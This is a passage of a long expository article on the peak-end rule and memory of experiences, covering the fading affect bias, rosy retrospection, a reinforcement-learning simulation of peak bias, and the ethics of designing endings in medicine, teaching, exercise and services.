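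Soon after unpacking, people strongly preferred the boxes with early treasures. They also overestimated what these boxes were worth, by about 10% according to Duke Today. The supplement from Sinclair and colleagues compares the estimates across the six studies with same-day tests. People valued boxes with late treasures no more highly than boxes with evenly spread ones, so a good ending did not raise their estimates. The advantage of early over late treasures was reliable in five of the six studies. In the other study, which used an interleaved version of the task, the advantage was about half as large and could have been due to chance. Making participants more active or more passive had no significant effect.

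In the memory tests, people were worse at saying which objects in the early-treasure boxes had been valuable. This doesn't fit a simple accessibility account. If people overvalued a box because its treasures came to mind easily, they should have remembered the treasures in their favourite boxes best. Sinclair and colleagues suggest that people had attached the value to the box itself and not to the objects in it. If so, the judgment was a first impression that people formed during the unpacking and then stored.

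Two results complicate this explanation. People who gave higher estimates of an early-treasure box were no worse than others at remembering which of its objects were valuable. They should have been worse if the two kinds of memory traded off directly. People were also especially good at remembering which box the early treasures had come from, so the objects may have come to mind along with the box, even if people had forgotten their exact value.

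### After a night

Other participants judged the boxes for the first time the next day. They did not favour early treasures, and liked boxes with a cluster equally well whether it came at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. Their memory for valuable objects did not differ between boxes either. Sinclair called these choices "more rational" in Duke Today. But the boxes with evenly spread treasures were worth just as much, so people had nothing to gain by preferring clusters. A preference for clusters after a night looks more like an effect of peaks without an effect of endings.

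The delay included both sleep and many waking hours, so the result doesn't show that sleep made the difference. The result is also hard to reconcile with Montgomery and Unnava's holidays, where a delay made people favour a good beginning, because here a delay removed that preference. The two tasks differ in many ways, including the length of the delay and whether people expected to make a choice. Perhaps a short delay mainly weakens the memory of the latest items, while a night lets people's memories of the whole box settle. Nobody has tested this explanation on both tasks. There is a similar gap in work with animals. *Biases in preferences for sequences of outcomes in monkeys* tested end biases only at a delay of half a second, and raises the possibility that a longer delay would produce a different pattern.

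In their last study, Sinclair and colleagues found that people who judged the boxes soon after unpacking them kept their preference for early treasures. The delay changed people's preferences only if they had not already judged the boxes. People who had already done so seem to have stored their judgment and reused it.

This weakens the evidence from Redelmeier and Kahneman's long-term follow-up, which seemed to show that recency alone does not explain the influence of endings. The patients had already judged their pain an hour after the procedure, and some may have later repeated that judgment, which they made while the ending was still fresh in memory. A better test would wait months before asking some patients for their first judgment, although feelings about an event can change over that time.

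The garage-sale experiment, like those of Tully and Meyvis, is evidence against the idea that the last moment has extra weight simply because it is last. It doesn't refute the peak-end rule for pain, because its participants were judging money. An object's price is the same whatever came before it, whereas a milder pain after a severe one can bring relief.

### A peak bias in artificial learners

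Veselý, Todorov and colleagues (2026), in *Trace-Mediated Peak Bias*, locate the bias in a different process, the gradual learning of values from rewards. They work in reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science in which a program, called an agent, learns how much reward to expect from each situation, or state. After every step, the agent compares its estimate with what happened:

error = r + γV(next state) − V(current state).

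Here r is the reward just received, V is the estimate of all the reward still to come, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. The agent then adjusts its estimates to reduce the error. It also has to work out which earlier states led to a reward, a problem called credit assignment. One solution is an eligibility trace, a fading record of the states it has recently visited. A number λ between 0 and 1 sets how slowly the record fades.

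The researchers trained a small neural network on two paths of 10 steps each. The steady path gave a reward of 2 at every step, 20 in all. The peak path gave 10 at the third step, 6 at the last and nothing at the others, 16 in all. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.95, the true values of the paths are about 16.05 and 12.81. Yet after 1,000 rounds of training with λ between 0.15 and 0.50, the network's estimated value was higher for the peak path.

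Veselý and colleagues attribute this to the large error that a large reward produces. All the network's estimates share the same internal weights, so one large error can change them more than many small errors do. The bias vanished when the researchers used RMSprop, a training method that scales down unusually large adjustments. They conclude that the peak-end rule emerges in any system that learns this way without such scaling, and that the human brain may be such a system.

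No human data support that conclusion. The paper reports only simulations, with one small network and one pair of paths. The peak path has both the higher peak and the higher ending, so the result can't show that the ending mattered. The training formula suggests that the ending hardly mattered, because the formula multiplies the error by λ again at each later step. With λ at 0.5, the error at the last step has only about 0.2% of the weight of the error at the first. Both paths are also the same length, so the simulation doesn't test duration neglect.

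The formula also suggests a simpler explanation for part of the bias. If the network learns slowly about late rewards, its preference will depend mostly on the early ones, and rewards over the first three steps total 10 on the peak path but only 6 on the steady one. Moving the peak to the eighth step would help separate the effect of slow learning from any effect of the peak's size. Slow learning alone would not explain the overestimate of the peak path that the researchers report.

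The network also estimates a different quantity from the one people report after a film or a colonoscopy. Its estimate is a prediction of future reward, learned over hundreds of repetitions, and is closer to predicted utility than to remembered utility. People evaluate a single episode after it ends, and 10 seconds of typing letters was enough to change their evaluation of a list they had already finished. The simulation has no interval between experience and judgment, and no step in which the network retrieves a past episode.

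## How memories of feeling change with time and guide later choices

People can keep revising their view of an experience for weeks or years after it ends, and three effects are easily confused. Suppose a couple spend a wet week camping and, asked several times a day, rate their enjoyment at 5 out of 10 on average. If they rate the week 6 as they pack the car, because the last evening was fine, their summary is already biased in the way the peak-end rule describes. If they rate it 8 a month later, their summary has grown more favourable. The feelings a memory evokes can also change. One of them may remember the night the tent flooded as clearly as ever, and still call it miserable, but no longer feel angry when thinking about it.

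A memory can lose its feeling in this way because remembering a feeling is different from having it again. *Enduring Pain for Money* (Read and Loewenstein, 1999) describes a study by Morley in which people recalled a painful experience and none reported feeling the pain again.

### Rosy retrospection

Mitchell, Thompson and colleagues (1997), in *Temporal Adjustments in the Evaluation of Events*, surveyed people before, during and after a trip to Europe, a Thanksgiving holiday or a three-week bicycle tour of California. In all three studies, people expected to enjoy the event more than they did at the time, and they later remembered enjoying it more than they had. Psychologists call this memory bias rosy retrospection.

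People had more negative thoughts during the events, apparently because of distractions, disappointment and a less positive view of themselves. The cyclists complained of heavy rain, dull companions and exhaustion. These effects were short-lived, and within days people evaluated the events much more positively.

Such a quick recovery makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement came with time. People who remember a holiday favourably a few days later may have judged it much the same on the journey home, so researchers need to ask for an overall judgement more than once. In *What to Do on Spring Break?*, Wirtz and colleagues asked students for theirs two to four days after the holiday and again about four weeks after it. Both times, the students remembered enjoying the break more than they had reported during it, by at least 0.6 standard deviations, so the difference had already appeared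 within days.

The students remembered both good and bad feelings as stronger than they had been. Wirtz and colleagues suggest that people who anticipate or remember a holiday think of its notable events and leave out the uneventful stretches. A dull hour on a bus lowers the average for both joy and irritation, so forgetting it makes both seem stronger.

People's beliefs can also shape what they remember. Read and Loewenstein cite a study by McFarland, Ross and DeCourville (1989) that compared women's daily reports of distress with their later memories. The daily reports showed little or no rise in distress during menstruation, but the women remembered a rise, in line with their beliefs about its effects. Similarly, someone who believes that holidays are fun may remember a mediocre one as better than it was. The spring-break data fit this idea, because students' expectations tended to influence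 their memories even after the researchers accounted for how the break had felt.

Psychology in Action's *Seeing the World Through a Rosy-Colored Lens*, drawing on earlier work by Mitchell and Thompson, says rosy retrospection is more likely for pleasant events that people take part in and control, and that involve no important decisions. By contrast, in most of the studies of pain that Read and Loewenstein reviewed, patients rated a past pain about the same after a long delay as they had at the time. However, some patients may have remembered their rating rather than the pain itself.

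### The fading affect bias

The fading affect bias is the tendency for the feelings attached to unpleasant memories to weaken faster than those attached to pleasant ones. To measure it, researchers ask people to rate how pleasant or unpleasant an event feels to remember now, usually on a scale from −3 to 3, and compare this with a rating of how the event felt when it happened. A feeling that goes from −3 to −1 has faded by 2 points, and so has one that goes from 3 to 1. The bias is present if unpleasant feelings fade by more points on average than pleasant ones.

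According to Walker and Skowronski (2009), in *The Fading Affect Bias*, Cason first reported the pattern in 1932. Holmes found it again in 1970, when 26 people kept diaries and rated their memories a week later. Modern research began with *Autobiographical memory* (Walker, Vogl and Thompson, 1997). In its largest study, about 40 students kept a diary of unusual events and rated each one when they recorded it and again roughly three months later. The researchers also tested six people after a year and one person after four and a half years.

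Feelings weakened with time, and unpleasant feelings weakened more, but the results for the longer periods come from so few people that they can only illustrate the trend. A later study by Ritchie and colleagues (2009), summarised by Walker and Skowronski, examined more than 1,200 events over a year. Feelings had faded for 51% of the unpleasant events and 37% of the pleasant ones, and had reversed for 6% of the unpleasant events and 1% of the pleasant ones. The published percentages for unpleasant events add up to 105, so they can only be approximate. They still show that the bias is a difference between averages, since many bad memories stayed as upsetting as before and about one in ten became more upsetting.

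The bias has also appeared outside the United States. *A pancultural perspective on the fading affect bias in autobiographical memory* (2014), by Ritchie and colleagues, reported it in all 10 cultures studied, using over 2,400 events from 562 people. However, Neuroskeptic (2014), in *Around the world, things look better in hindsight*, notes that all the participants were fluent in English and took the tests in English. Ritchie and colleagues cautioned that the bias might have different causes in different places.

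### Could the bias be an artefact?

Part of the bias could come from regression to the mean. Any rating contains some chance error, so events with extreme ratings tend to be rated closer to the person's average the next time. That average is usually on the pleasant side. *Life Is Pleasant—and Memory Helps to Keep It That Way!* (Walker, Skowronski and Thompson, 2003) combined eight sets of diaries containing 23,202 events from 229 people, who had rated about 60% of the events as pleasant and 26% as unpleasant. An unpleasant event is therefore further from the average than an equally intense pleasant one, so its rating should move more.

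Suppose that a person's events average 0.5, and that a second rating is typically 80% as far from this average as the first:

second rating = 0.5 + 0.8 × (first rating − 0.5).

Events first rated −2 will then average −1.5 the second time, and events first rated 2 will average 1.7. The unpleasant events seem to have faded by 0.5 and the pleasant ones by only 0.3, even if the person's feelings have not changed.

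Walker, Skowronski and Thompson argue that the fading is genuine because pleasant and unpleasant events started out equally intense, but the example shows that this doesn't answer the objection. The way the bias changes over time is better evidence. According to *Marijuana Consumption and Reactivity Are Positively Associated with the Fading Affect Bias*, the bias begins within 12 hours of an event, stays constant for about three months and then increases. Chance error alone should not produce a larger gap after a year than after a month.

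Selective recall is another possible explanation. People asked to think of a few unpleasant events may choose ones they have come to terms with. Diary studies reduce this problem because people record the events before anyone knows which feelings will fade. Participants in the 1997 studies also remembered pleasant and unpleasant events almost equally clearly. Some may have left painful events out of their diaries, although many wrote about deaths and romantic troubles.

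Diaries also avoid a weakness of the quicker method, in which people recall an event and rate both how it felt then and how it feels now. *Overestimating the intensity of negative emotion in autobiographical memory* (2024) examined memories of the September 11 attacks and the COVID-19 pandemic and found that people tended to overestimate how bad they had felt. If someone remembers a −2 as a −3, the measured fading is one point too large.

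Hoehne and Zimprich (2025), in *Evidence for a fading affect bias in subjectively assessed affect changes*, avoided the subtraction by asking people directly how the feeling had changed, and they still found the bias. But the answers may reflect people's beliefs about fading. Crawford and Marsh (2023), in *Time heals all wounds*, found that people expect pleasant feelings to fade more in the short term and unpleasant feelings to fade more in the long term.

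### Retelling, coping and exceptions

Talking about an event seems to contribute to the bias. Skowronski and colleagues (2004), as described by Walker and Skowronski, found a stronger bias for events that people had told others about at least 10 times than for events they had told others about no more than five times. Because people might prefer to talk about bad experiences they have already got over, the researchers also ran an experiment, in a setting that resembled speed dating. Each participant recalled six events, and the researchers randomly chose which ones the participant would describe to others two or three times and which the participant would keep private.

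When people retold events more often, unpleasant memories lost more of their feeling, while pleasant ones kept theirs or became more intense. Regression to the mean can't explain the difference, because the events people retold were chosen at random. The listener may matter too. *A Fading Affect Bias First* reports that retelling is more strongly linked to the fading affect bias when listeners respond than when they don't. Muir and Brown, in *The COVID-19 pandemic disrupted the healthy fading of emotions in autobiographical memory*, linked a disruption of the bias in the United Kingdom to how much people confided in others face to face.

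Many researchers see retelling as part of a wider process of coping. In 1991 Taylor proposed that people respond to a bad event by drawing heavily on their physical, mental and social resources, and then work to reduce its impact. Good events seldom require as much of either response. Some people reduce the impact by reinterpreting the event. For example, a scholar who was distressed at losing her post may feel relief when she looks back on it after finding a better job. Walker and Skowronski speculate that fading helps people keep a positive view of themselves and stay hopeful about the future.

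If fading is part of healthy coping, it should be weaker in people who cope less well. Walker and colleagues compared 19 mildly depressed people with 46 others. Pleasant and unpleasant feelings faded equally in the depressed group, while the others showed the usual bias, with unpleasant feelings fading more. A second study of 337 students found that the bias weakened as depression scores rose. However, participants in the first study rated their original feelings from memory, and low mood could have affected those ratings. Regression to the mean could also account for part of the result. If a depressed person's events average 0 rather than 0.5, the formula above predicts equal fading for pleasant and unpleasant events.

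Guilt is a clearer exception. *Guilt Endures While Anger Fades* (Buzzo, Cardenas Egusquiza and Berntsen, 2026) reports two studies, each with at least 289 people, in which people felt worse when remembering wrongs they had committed than they had felt at the time. Their feelings about wrongs that others had done to them faded as usual. Unpleasant feelings about sexual experiences fade more slowly than those about everyday events, according to *Negative emotions tied to sexual experiences take longer to fade* (Dolan, 2026).

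### Which memory predicts the wish to go back?

Changes in memory matter for choice if people decide by what they remember. As Read and Loewenstein explain, someone who remembers an experience as better than it was will put too much effort into repeating it, or too little into avoiding it. Someone who remembers it as worse will make the opposite mistake. But a faded feeling need not mislead, because a person can stop being upset about an accident and still know it was serious.

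The spring-break study tested which kind of utility best predicts the wish to repeat an experience. Wirtz and colleagues analysed data from 41 students, whose holidays lasted eight days on average. Before the break, the students rated how much they expected to enjoy it. During the break, a handheld computer prompted them seven times a day to report how they felt, and afterwards they rated how they remembered feeling. About five weeks after the break, they answered on a scale from 1 to 7 whether they would take the same holiday again, knowing what they now knew.

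Students who had reported a better time during the break were keener to repeat it, but those who remembered a better time were keener still. When the researchers put expected, momentary and remembered experience into one analysis, only remembered experience predicted the wish to repeat. Momentary experience seemed to affect the wish through memory. Its direct effect was not significant, even though averaging dozens of reports made it the more reliable measure. The pattern was the same for positive feelings, negative feelings and overall enjoyment.

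With 41 students, the study could easily have missed a modest direct effect of momentary experience. Its measure of the wish to repeat the holiday also favoured memory. "Would you take this same vacation over again" is close to asking for another retrospective evaluation, and students answered it only about a week after their last one. Anything that affected their view of the holiday that month could have raised or lowered both answers.

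Similarly, *Remembered experiences and revisit intentions* (Barnes, Mattsson and Sørensen, 2017) reported that safari park visitors' longer-term memories had the strongest influence on whether they intended to return, stronger than their predictions before the visit.

### Unusual memories and repeated mistakes

People also use their memories to predict how a future event will feel, and the memories that come to mind may be unusual. In *The Least Likely of Times*, Morewedge, Gilbert and Wilson (2005) asked railway passengers to remember missing a train and to predict how they would feel if they missed one that day. Some passengers could describe any occasion, while others had to describe the worst one. Those who could describe any occasion remembered ones about as bad as those the other group described, and they predicted feeling worse than that group did.

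The difference probably arose because passengers who had just described their worst missed train knew that the next one was unlikely to be so bad, while those who described the first example that came to mind may have taken it as typical. Passengers who described several occasions also made more moderate predictions. An accurate memory can therefore lead to a poor forecast if the person doesn't realise how rare the remembered event was.

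People could correct such errors by comparing their forecasts with what they later felt, but they can misremember those feelings. Wilson, Meyers and Gilbert (2003) found that supporters of both candidates in the 2000 US presidential election overestimated how much the result would affect their happiness, and later remembered feeling about as they had predicted. Schwarz and Xu (2011), in *Why don't we learn from poor choices*, argue that this is a general problem for consumers because people's expectations, choices and memories tend to agree, which gives them little reason to notice that the experience itself was different. Mitchell told the Association for Psychological Science that rosy retrospection may similarly help explain why people often repeat past mistakes.

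### Enduring pain for money

Read and Loewenstein recruited 82 students and staff at the University of Illinois for an experiment in which people made choices about pain with real consequences. All except a comparison group held one hand in water at about 2 °C for 30 seconds while screwing a nut on and off a bolt. Half of them believed the study was about how people perceive and remember cold, so they focused on the sensation. The other half thought it was about manual dexterity, which distracted them from the cold.

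The participants then considered 15 offers of $1, $3 or $5 to put a hand back in the water for between one and nine minutes. Some decided immediately and others after a week. They all knew that one offer, drawn at random, would take effect a week after they decided. On that day, they could revise their choices before the draw. The table shows the average number of offers each group accepted.

| Group | First decision | Revised decision a week later |
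|---|---|---|
| Attended to the cold, decided at once | 4.7 | 4.1 |
| Attended to the cold, decided after a week | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| Distracted, decided at once | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| Distracted, decided after a week | 5.6 | 4.8 |
| Never felt the water | 9.9 | 8.1 |

Distracted people accepted about twice as many offers after a week as immediately after the pain. Among those who had attended to the cold, the delay made no significant difference. Read and Loewenstein had predicted this from a theory that pain has both a sensory and an emotional part. People who attend to the cold store a description of the sensation, which they can use later. Distracted people mainly store the distress, which is strong at first, but they cannot feel it again once they are calm.

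This kind of misremembering can change the price people put on pain. Someone whose distress has faded may agree to repeat the pain for a few dollars, and would presumably pay little to avoid it. Someone who is still upset may demand or pay too much. The experiment can't show which group valued the pain correctly, because there is no independent measure of what the pain was worth. The groups were also small, with only 37 people in the two distracted groups combined.

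An early decision seemed to protect people from forgetting. Distracted people who had decided immediately still accepted only 3.1 offers a week later, while distracted people deciding for the first time after the same delay accepted 5.6. Across the experiment, 51% of participants accepted the same number of offers on both occasions. Similarly, in the garage-sale experiments, people who had already judged the boxes kept their original preference after a night.

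The comparison group, who had only heard about the water, expected about as much pain as the others remembered, but accepted more than twice as many offers. People evidently learned something from direct experience that affected their choices but not their ratings. Ratings of remembered pain may therefore be an incomplete guide to decision utility.

People were also less willing to accept longer immersions. Read and Loewenstein concluded that duration neglect occurs when people judge past experiences, and that duration matters a great deal when they choose a future pain of known length. But their form listed every duration next to a price, which made length hard to ignore. A person who relies on a memory of last year's treatment may have no such reminder of how long it lasted.

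### Other influences on choice

Many choices depend only partly on remembered feelings. A commuter may take the same crowded train every day out of habit. Someone who remembers a hotel fondly may not be able to afford it again, and a patient may accept an unpleasant treatment because a doctor advises it or there is no alternative. In the colonoscopy trial, patients with several reasons to return came back at almost the same rate whether or not their procedure had the gentler ending. Memory probably has more influence when people are free to choose and the options differ little in other ways, as in the choice between two cold-water trials.

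Wanting to repeat an experience is also different from repeating it. The students who said they would take the same holiday again did not have to pay for it, find the time or give up a trip somewhere new. Some people treasure the memory of a holiday but do not plan to return, because part of its appeal was its novelty. Wirtz and colleagues recognised that they had measured a stated wish and suggested that later studies observe behaviour directly. Researchers could record how people feel during a holiday, ask them a month later what they remember and then find out where they go the following year.

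## Designing endings in medicine, teaching, exercise, services and software

Anyone who wants people to remember an experience more favourably can ease its worst moment, improve its last one or reorder its parts. These changes affect the experience itself very differently. Suppose a patient would rate the pain of a procedure as 2, 8 and 5 in three equal periods.

| Change | Pain ratings | Sum | Mean | (Peak + end) / 2 |
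|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2-8-5 | 15 | 5 | 6.5 |
| Ease the worst period | 2-6-5 | 13 | 4.33 | 5.5 |
| Ease the last period | 2-8-3 | 13 | 4.33 | 5.5 |
| Add a milder period | 2-8-5-2 | 17 | 4.25 | 5 |
| Reorder the periods | 8-5-2 | 15 | 5 | 5 |

Adding a milder period at the end lowers the peak-end score as much as reordering does, but the patient suffers more in total. Reordering doesn't change the total, as long as each part feels the same wherever it comes. Easing an existing period is the safest choice because the sum, the mean and the peak-end score all improve, so the designer doesn't need to know which rule people follow.

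Doctors can ease the worst moment with pain relief, though this takes drugs and staff time and can cause side effects. Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, notes that this approach would suit procedures that are hard to prolong, such as bone marrow sampling. He also cites the 2022 meta-analysis as evidence that the peak matters more than the end.

### Medical procedures since the colonoscopy trial

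Researchers have since tried to use the rule in cervical screening and in cystoscopy, in which a doctor looks inside the bladder. In the cystoscopy work, staff extended the procedure by two minutes, during which they did nothing else to the patient. Armitage cites both uses as support for applying the rule in clinics but gives no results from either. He bases his case for a medical benefit on the 2003 colonoscopy trial, and writes that significantly more patients returned after the longer procedure. That difference was significant only after the researchers adjusted for other factors, so the benefit is less certain than he assumes.

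The timing of the patient's judgement matters too. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care*, a 2026 study, cites evidence that the influence of peaks and endings weakens somewhere between three and seven weeks after an experience. Field studies of patients usually collect one rating and don't state how long after the visit. A hospital that improves the ratings patients give as they leave may therefore do little to change how they feel when the next screening invitation arrives.

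### Easier problems at the end of study

Finn (2010), in *Ending on a High Note*, applied the cold-water design to studying by adding a less difficult stretch to the end of an effortful session. As with the cold water, people tended to view the longer version more favorably. Hoogerheide and Paas (2012), in *Remembered utility of unpleasant and pleasant learning experiences*, extended this work to primary school children learning English and Dutch word pairs. *Greater Cognitive Effort for Better Learning* reports that the unpleasant list had 30 extremely difficult pairs, and the extended version added 21 moderately difficult ones at the end. A second experiment used easy, pleasant lists. The children judged study sessions easier when they ended with the most pleasant part.

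An easier finish may also keep people working. Lai, Sevilla and colleagues (2023) found that people judged a whole activity less difficult when it ended with easier tasks, even though they had done more work. They were also more satisfied, persisted longer and completed more tasks overall.

The easy part of a task may not have to come last. The University of Maryland's *Remembered Success* describes the largest test, which involved 281 third graders and 289 sixth graders. Every child did a short mathematics task of 10 hard problems and a longer one of 10 hard problems and five easier ones. The easier problems came at the beginning, in the middle or at the end, depending on the child's group. Children of both ages preferred the longer task, but the position of the easier problems made little or no difference. Tech & Learning's *The Remembered Success Effect* reports that adults in earlier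 research also preferred tasks with extra chances of success, whether those came at the beginning or the end.

A plain average fits the children's choices better than the peak-end rule. Five easy problems lower the average difficulty by the same amount wherever they appear, but they change the ending only if they come last. The children may also have enjoyed getting answers right. If so, the longer task gave them more pleasure as well as more work, and they weren't mistaken to prefer it. The main drawback of adding easy problems is that they take up time the class could have spent on something else.

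### Exercise that gets easier

Exercise usually feels worse as it gets harder, so a session that gets steadily harder ends at its least pleasant point. Zenko, Ekkekakis and Ariely (2016), in *Can You Have Your Vigorous Exercise and Enjoy It Too?*, randomly assigned 46 adults to 15 minutes on a recumbent exercise bicycle, with the intensity either rising or falling throughout. People whose session got easier felt better afterwards, enjoyed it more, remembered it as more pleasant and expected more pleasure from future sessions. How steeply pleasure rose or fell during the ride explained 35% to 46% of the variance in remembered and predicted pleasure.

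This is a large effect for a change that doesn't have to reduce the amount of exercise. But it can't be attributed to memory alone, because a hard effort may feel better on fresh legs than on tired ones. If so, the people whose session got easier also felt better during it. That would still be useful to anyone planning a workout, but it makes the result weaker evidence for the peak-end rule.

Hutchinson, Jones and colleagues largely reproduced the effects with resistance exercise in 2020. In *Affective responses to increasing- and decreasing-intensity resistance training protocols* (2022), they followed 35 beginners over six training sessions. Pleasure fell during each session for the 18 whose sessions got harder as they went on, and rose for the 17 whose sessions got easier. Starting hard therefore changed how the training felt beyond the first, unfamiliar session. The groups were too small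 to show much about who would still be training a year later.

### Software tasks

Computer tasks allow the cleanest test of order because experimenters can rearrange identical steps. *The Effects of Interaction Sequencing on User Experience and Preference* (Cockburn, Quinn and Gutwin, 2017) reviews an experiment the three researchers published in 2015. Participants set 25 on-screen sliders, spread over five pages, to exact values. They then repeated the task with the sliders distributed differently and chose which version they would do again. The researchers intended pages with few sliders to be good moments and pages with many to be bad ones. In the condition that varied both peak and end, one version had only two sliders on its second page and three on its last, while the other finished with a page of eight and then a page of six. Participants' choices in this condition followed the peak-end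 rule. When the researchers varied only the peak or only the end, they found no significant preference.

A study of games gave the peak-end rule even less support. In 2016 Gutwin and others varied the difficulty of two casual games and, in a second experiment, how well the challenge matched each player's skill. Only one of eight comparisons showed the predicted preference. Players noticed the changes in challenge but didn't prefer one order over another.

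Cockburn and colleagues (2017) had people drag a square onto a target. Sometimes the software helped by snapping the square into place, and sometimes it snapped the square to the wrong place and people had to pick it up again. In the first experiment, 29 of 46 students preferred a series with the helpful tasks at the end to one with them at the start. Also, 29 of 46 preferred to have the obstructive tasks at the start. Chance could produce either result fairly easily.

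In the second experiment, the researchers made the obstruction worse and added either four helpful or four obstructive tasks to a simpler background of 12 ordinary ones.

| Comparison | Share preferring the first version | Could chance explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful tasks last, or first | 68% of 37 | Just unlikely (p = 0.047) |
| Helpful tasks last, or in the middle | 81% of 37 | Very unlikely |
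| Helpful tasks first, or in the middle | 51% of 37 | Yes |
| Obstructive tasks first, or last | 74% of 35 | Unlikely (p = 0.006) |
| Obstructive tasks in the middle, or last | 60% of 35 | Yes |
| Obstructive tasks in the middle, or first | 37% of 35 | Yes |

Endings affected preferences in three of the four comparisons that involved them, and beginnings had no detectable effect of their own. The two versions in each pair contained the same tasks, and their times, where reported, were nearly equal. This is therefore good evidence that order alone can change a preference, at least among computer science students doing dragging tasks for half a minute.

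The effect may fade by the end of the next task. When people had just finished the series with the helpful ending, 94% chose it over the series with the helpful start, but only 42% did when it came first. Order made no such difference when people compared an obstructive ending with an obstructive start. Cockburn and colleagues suggest that the preference may be temporary, and call for tests of whether it lasts for days or weeks.

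A designer can also decorate some steps instead of moving them. Xie and Li (2026), in *The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks*, gave 56 students one of four versions of a word-learning app. They added colour and friendly, human-like graphics to the task-completion page, the final check-in page, both or neither. Decorating either page raised the students' overall rating, but decorating one helped less if the other was already decorated. Each group had only 14 students, and the researchers didn't test decorating a page in the middle of the lesson, which might have worked just as well.

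### When the best part belongs last

Services such as tours, concerts and spa treatments contain several activities, and managers often choose the order. Das Gupta, Karmarkar and Roels (2016), in *The Design of Experiential Services with Acclimation and Memory Decay*, worked out the best schedule for a customer who both gets used to a service and gradually forgets it. A simplified version shows how these two processes interact. Customers compare the quality of each activity with a standard, which starts at zero and moves halfway towards the latest quality after every activity:

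felt value = quality − standard,

new standard = old standard + ½ × (quality − old standard).

Suppose customers later add up the felt values, giving each activity a fifth less weight than the one after it. For activities of quality 2, 5 and 8 in rising order, the felt values are 2, 4 and 5, and the remembered total is about 9.5. In falling order, the good opening raises the standard for the later activities, so the felt values are 8, 1 and −2.5, and the remembered total is about 3.4.

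In this example, the rising order also gives a better experience at the time. Without any forgetting, the felt values add up to 11 in rising order and 6.5 in falling order. Reordering leaves total utility unchanged only if people don't get used to things.

A longer service can need its activities in a different order. Raising the quality of one activity by a point improves that activity but makes every later one feel worse. The table gives the net effect on the remembered total.

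| Activities before the end | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net effect | 1.00 | 0.30 | −0.01 | −0.13 | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.15 | −0.13 |

With five activities or fewer, later activities always have a larger effect, so the schedule should run from worst to best. With eight, the weakest activity should go in the middle and a better one should come first. A good first activity still makes the ones that follow disappointing, but customers have forgotten much of that disappointment by the end.

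Das Gupta and colleagues reached the same general result. A short experience should improve steadily, with most of the time spent on its best activities. A long one should start well, dip and then rise steeply, with most of the time spent on the weakest activities so that the final rise feels as large as possible. A customer could therefore receive the lowest level of service for much of a long day so that they remember the day more favorably.

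The best place for the highlight depends on the assumptions made about customers. Li, Dai and Qi point out that in the 2016 model the best activity must come first or last, while real services often put it in the middle. In *A Theory of Interior Peaks* they show that the middle can be best if customers forget some activities faster than others, and forget the highlight at a moderate rate. *The Engineering of Consumer Experiences Under Affect Assimilation and Quality Contrast* adds that the mood from one activity can carry over into the next, which is a reason to open with the best activity. When things may go wrong, it can also help to hold the best activity in reserve. Only an experiment with real customers could show that any of these schedules works.

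### What the guides advise

Practical guides usually leave out these complications. Laws of UX's *Peak-End Rule*, a reference page for interface designers, states that people judge an experience largely by its peak and end "rather than the total sum or average of every moment". The 2022 meta-analysis found that the average predicts people's judgements about as well as the peak and end do. The guide cites the email service Mailchimp, which marks an important moment for new users with an illustration instead of a plain confirmation message. The illustration doesn't burden users and may please them, but the experiments on sliders and games give little reason to expect a reliable effect.

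University Affairs' *Practical strategies to end your courses on a high note* moves directly from the cold-water and colonoscopy studies to nine activities for the end of a semester. A good final class is worthwhile even if those findings don't apply to a semester, which lasts months and has many separate classes, unlike a single short trial in cold water.

Cockburn and colleagues give more cautious advice that would hold under most of the rival rules. Designers should not put an extra demand at the end of a checkout or wait until the last page to tell people about a mistake they made on the first. Catching the mistake early saves people work and avoids a bad ending.

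### Rearranging and polishing

Rearranging an experience is the easiest change to defend when its parts, length and cost stay the same. People often choose to have things improve over time, as when they plan to see an annoying aunt before a good friend. A trainer can explain why the hardest part of a session comes first without defeating the purpose. The main reason for caution is that the old order may have been useful. A lecturer might put the hardest material early because students are still alert.

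Improving only the ending of a poor service is harder to justify. Suppose a company keeps callers on hold for 40 minutes, then has a charming agent answer and end the call with a small gift. If callers remember the call as pleasant, they may stay with a company they would otherwise have left, and wait another 40 minutes the next time. The company could instead spend the money on more agents, which would improve both the experience and the memory. A good ending is less troubling when it repairs something, as a refund for a faulty product does, because the customer then has a real reason to think better of the company.

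### Adding pain and asking for consent

Adding mild pain so that a patient returns for screening has a better aim, since finding a disease early could save the patient's life. Armitage accepts that this could benefit patients and make good use of health services, but argues that a doctor who does it secretly fails to respect the patient's autonomy. Doctors needn't explain every detail of a procedure, but they should disclose what a patient is likely to find significant, which would probably include a few more minutes of pain with no immediate medical benefit. A nudge changes how options are presented but leaves people free to choose. Armitage rejects the comparison with a nudge because patients can't refuse an extension they don't know about.

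Under the doctrine of double effect, some ethicists permit a harmful side effect if the doctor intends only the good effect, has no other way to achieve it and keeps the harm in proportion. Armitage thinks extending the procedure fails this test because the doctor intends the extra pain as a means to a better memory. That is doubtful, because the memory improves when the last minutes are milder, and would presumably improve even more if they didn't hurt at all. The pain looks more like a side effect of leaving the instrument in place. His other objection is stronger, because there are other ways to encourage people to return for screening.

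Telling patients about the added pain doesn't settle whether a doctor should add it, a difficulty the 1993 cold-water paper had already identified. Patients told in advance would probably refuse, yet people who have tried both versions tend to prefer the longer one. Whichever preference the doctor follows, the patient can object that the other should have counted. Which one should count depends on whether wellbeing lies in the experience or in the memory.

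The evidence for the second preference is also thinner than this description suggests. It comes from students who held their hands in cold water, rather than from patients, and about a third of them chose the shorter trial. If doctors extend every procedure because most people would prefer it afterwards, some patients will go through a longer procedure that they wouldn't prefer even then.

Telling patients that a procedure will be extended, and why, might not ruin the effect. Armitage compares the effect to a placebo, which may stop working once the patient knows what it is, but he recognises that researchers still have to test this. Some students chose the longer cold-water trial even though they knew it had lasted longer, but they didn't know why the experimenters had added the extra time. Researchers could tell one group of patients about the extension and its purpose, let them decline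 it, record how many accept, and compare the group's memories with those of patients who had the standard procedure.

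## Happiness as the sum of moments over time

The case against secretly prolonging a painful procedure assumes that a patient's pain has a total, and that the extra minutes add to it. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman and colleagues worked out what such a total would be and what people must accept in order to use one. If u(t) is moment utility at time t and an experience lasts from 0 to T, then

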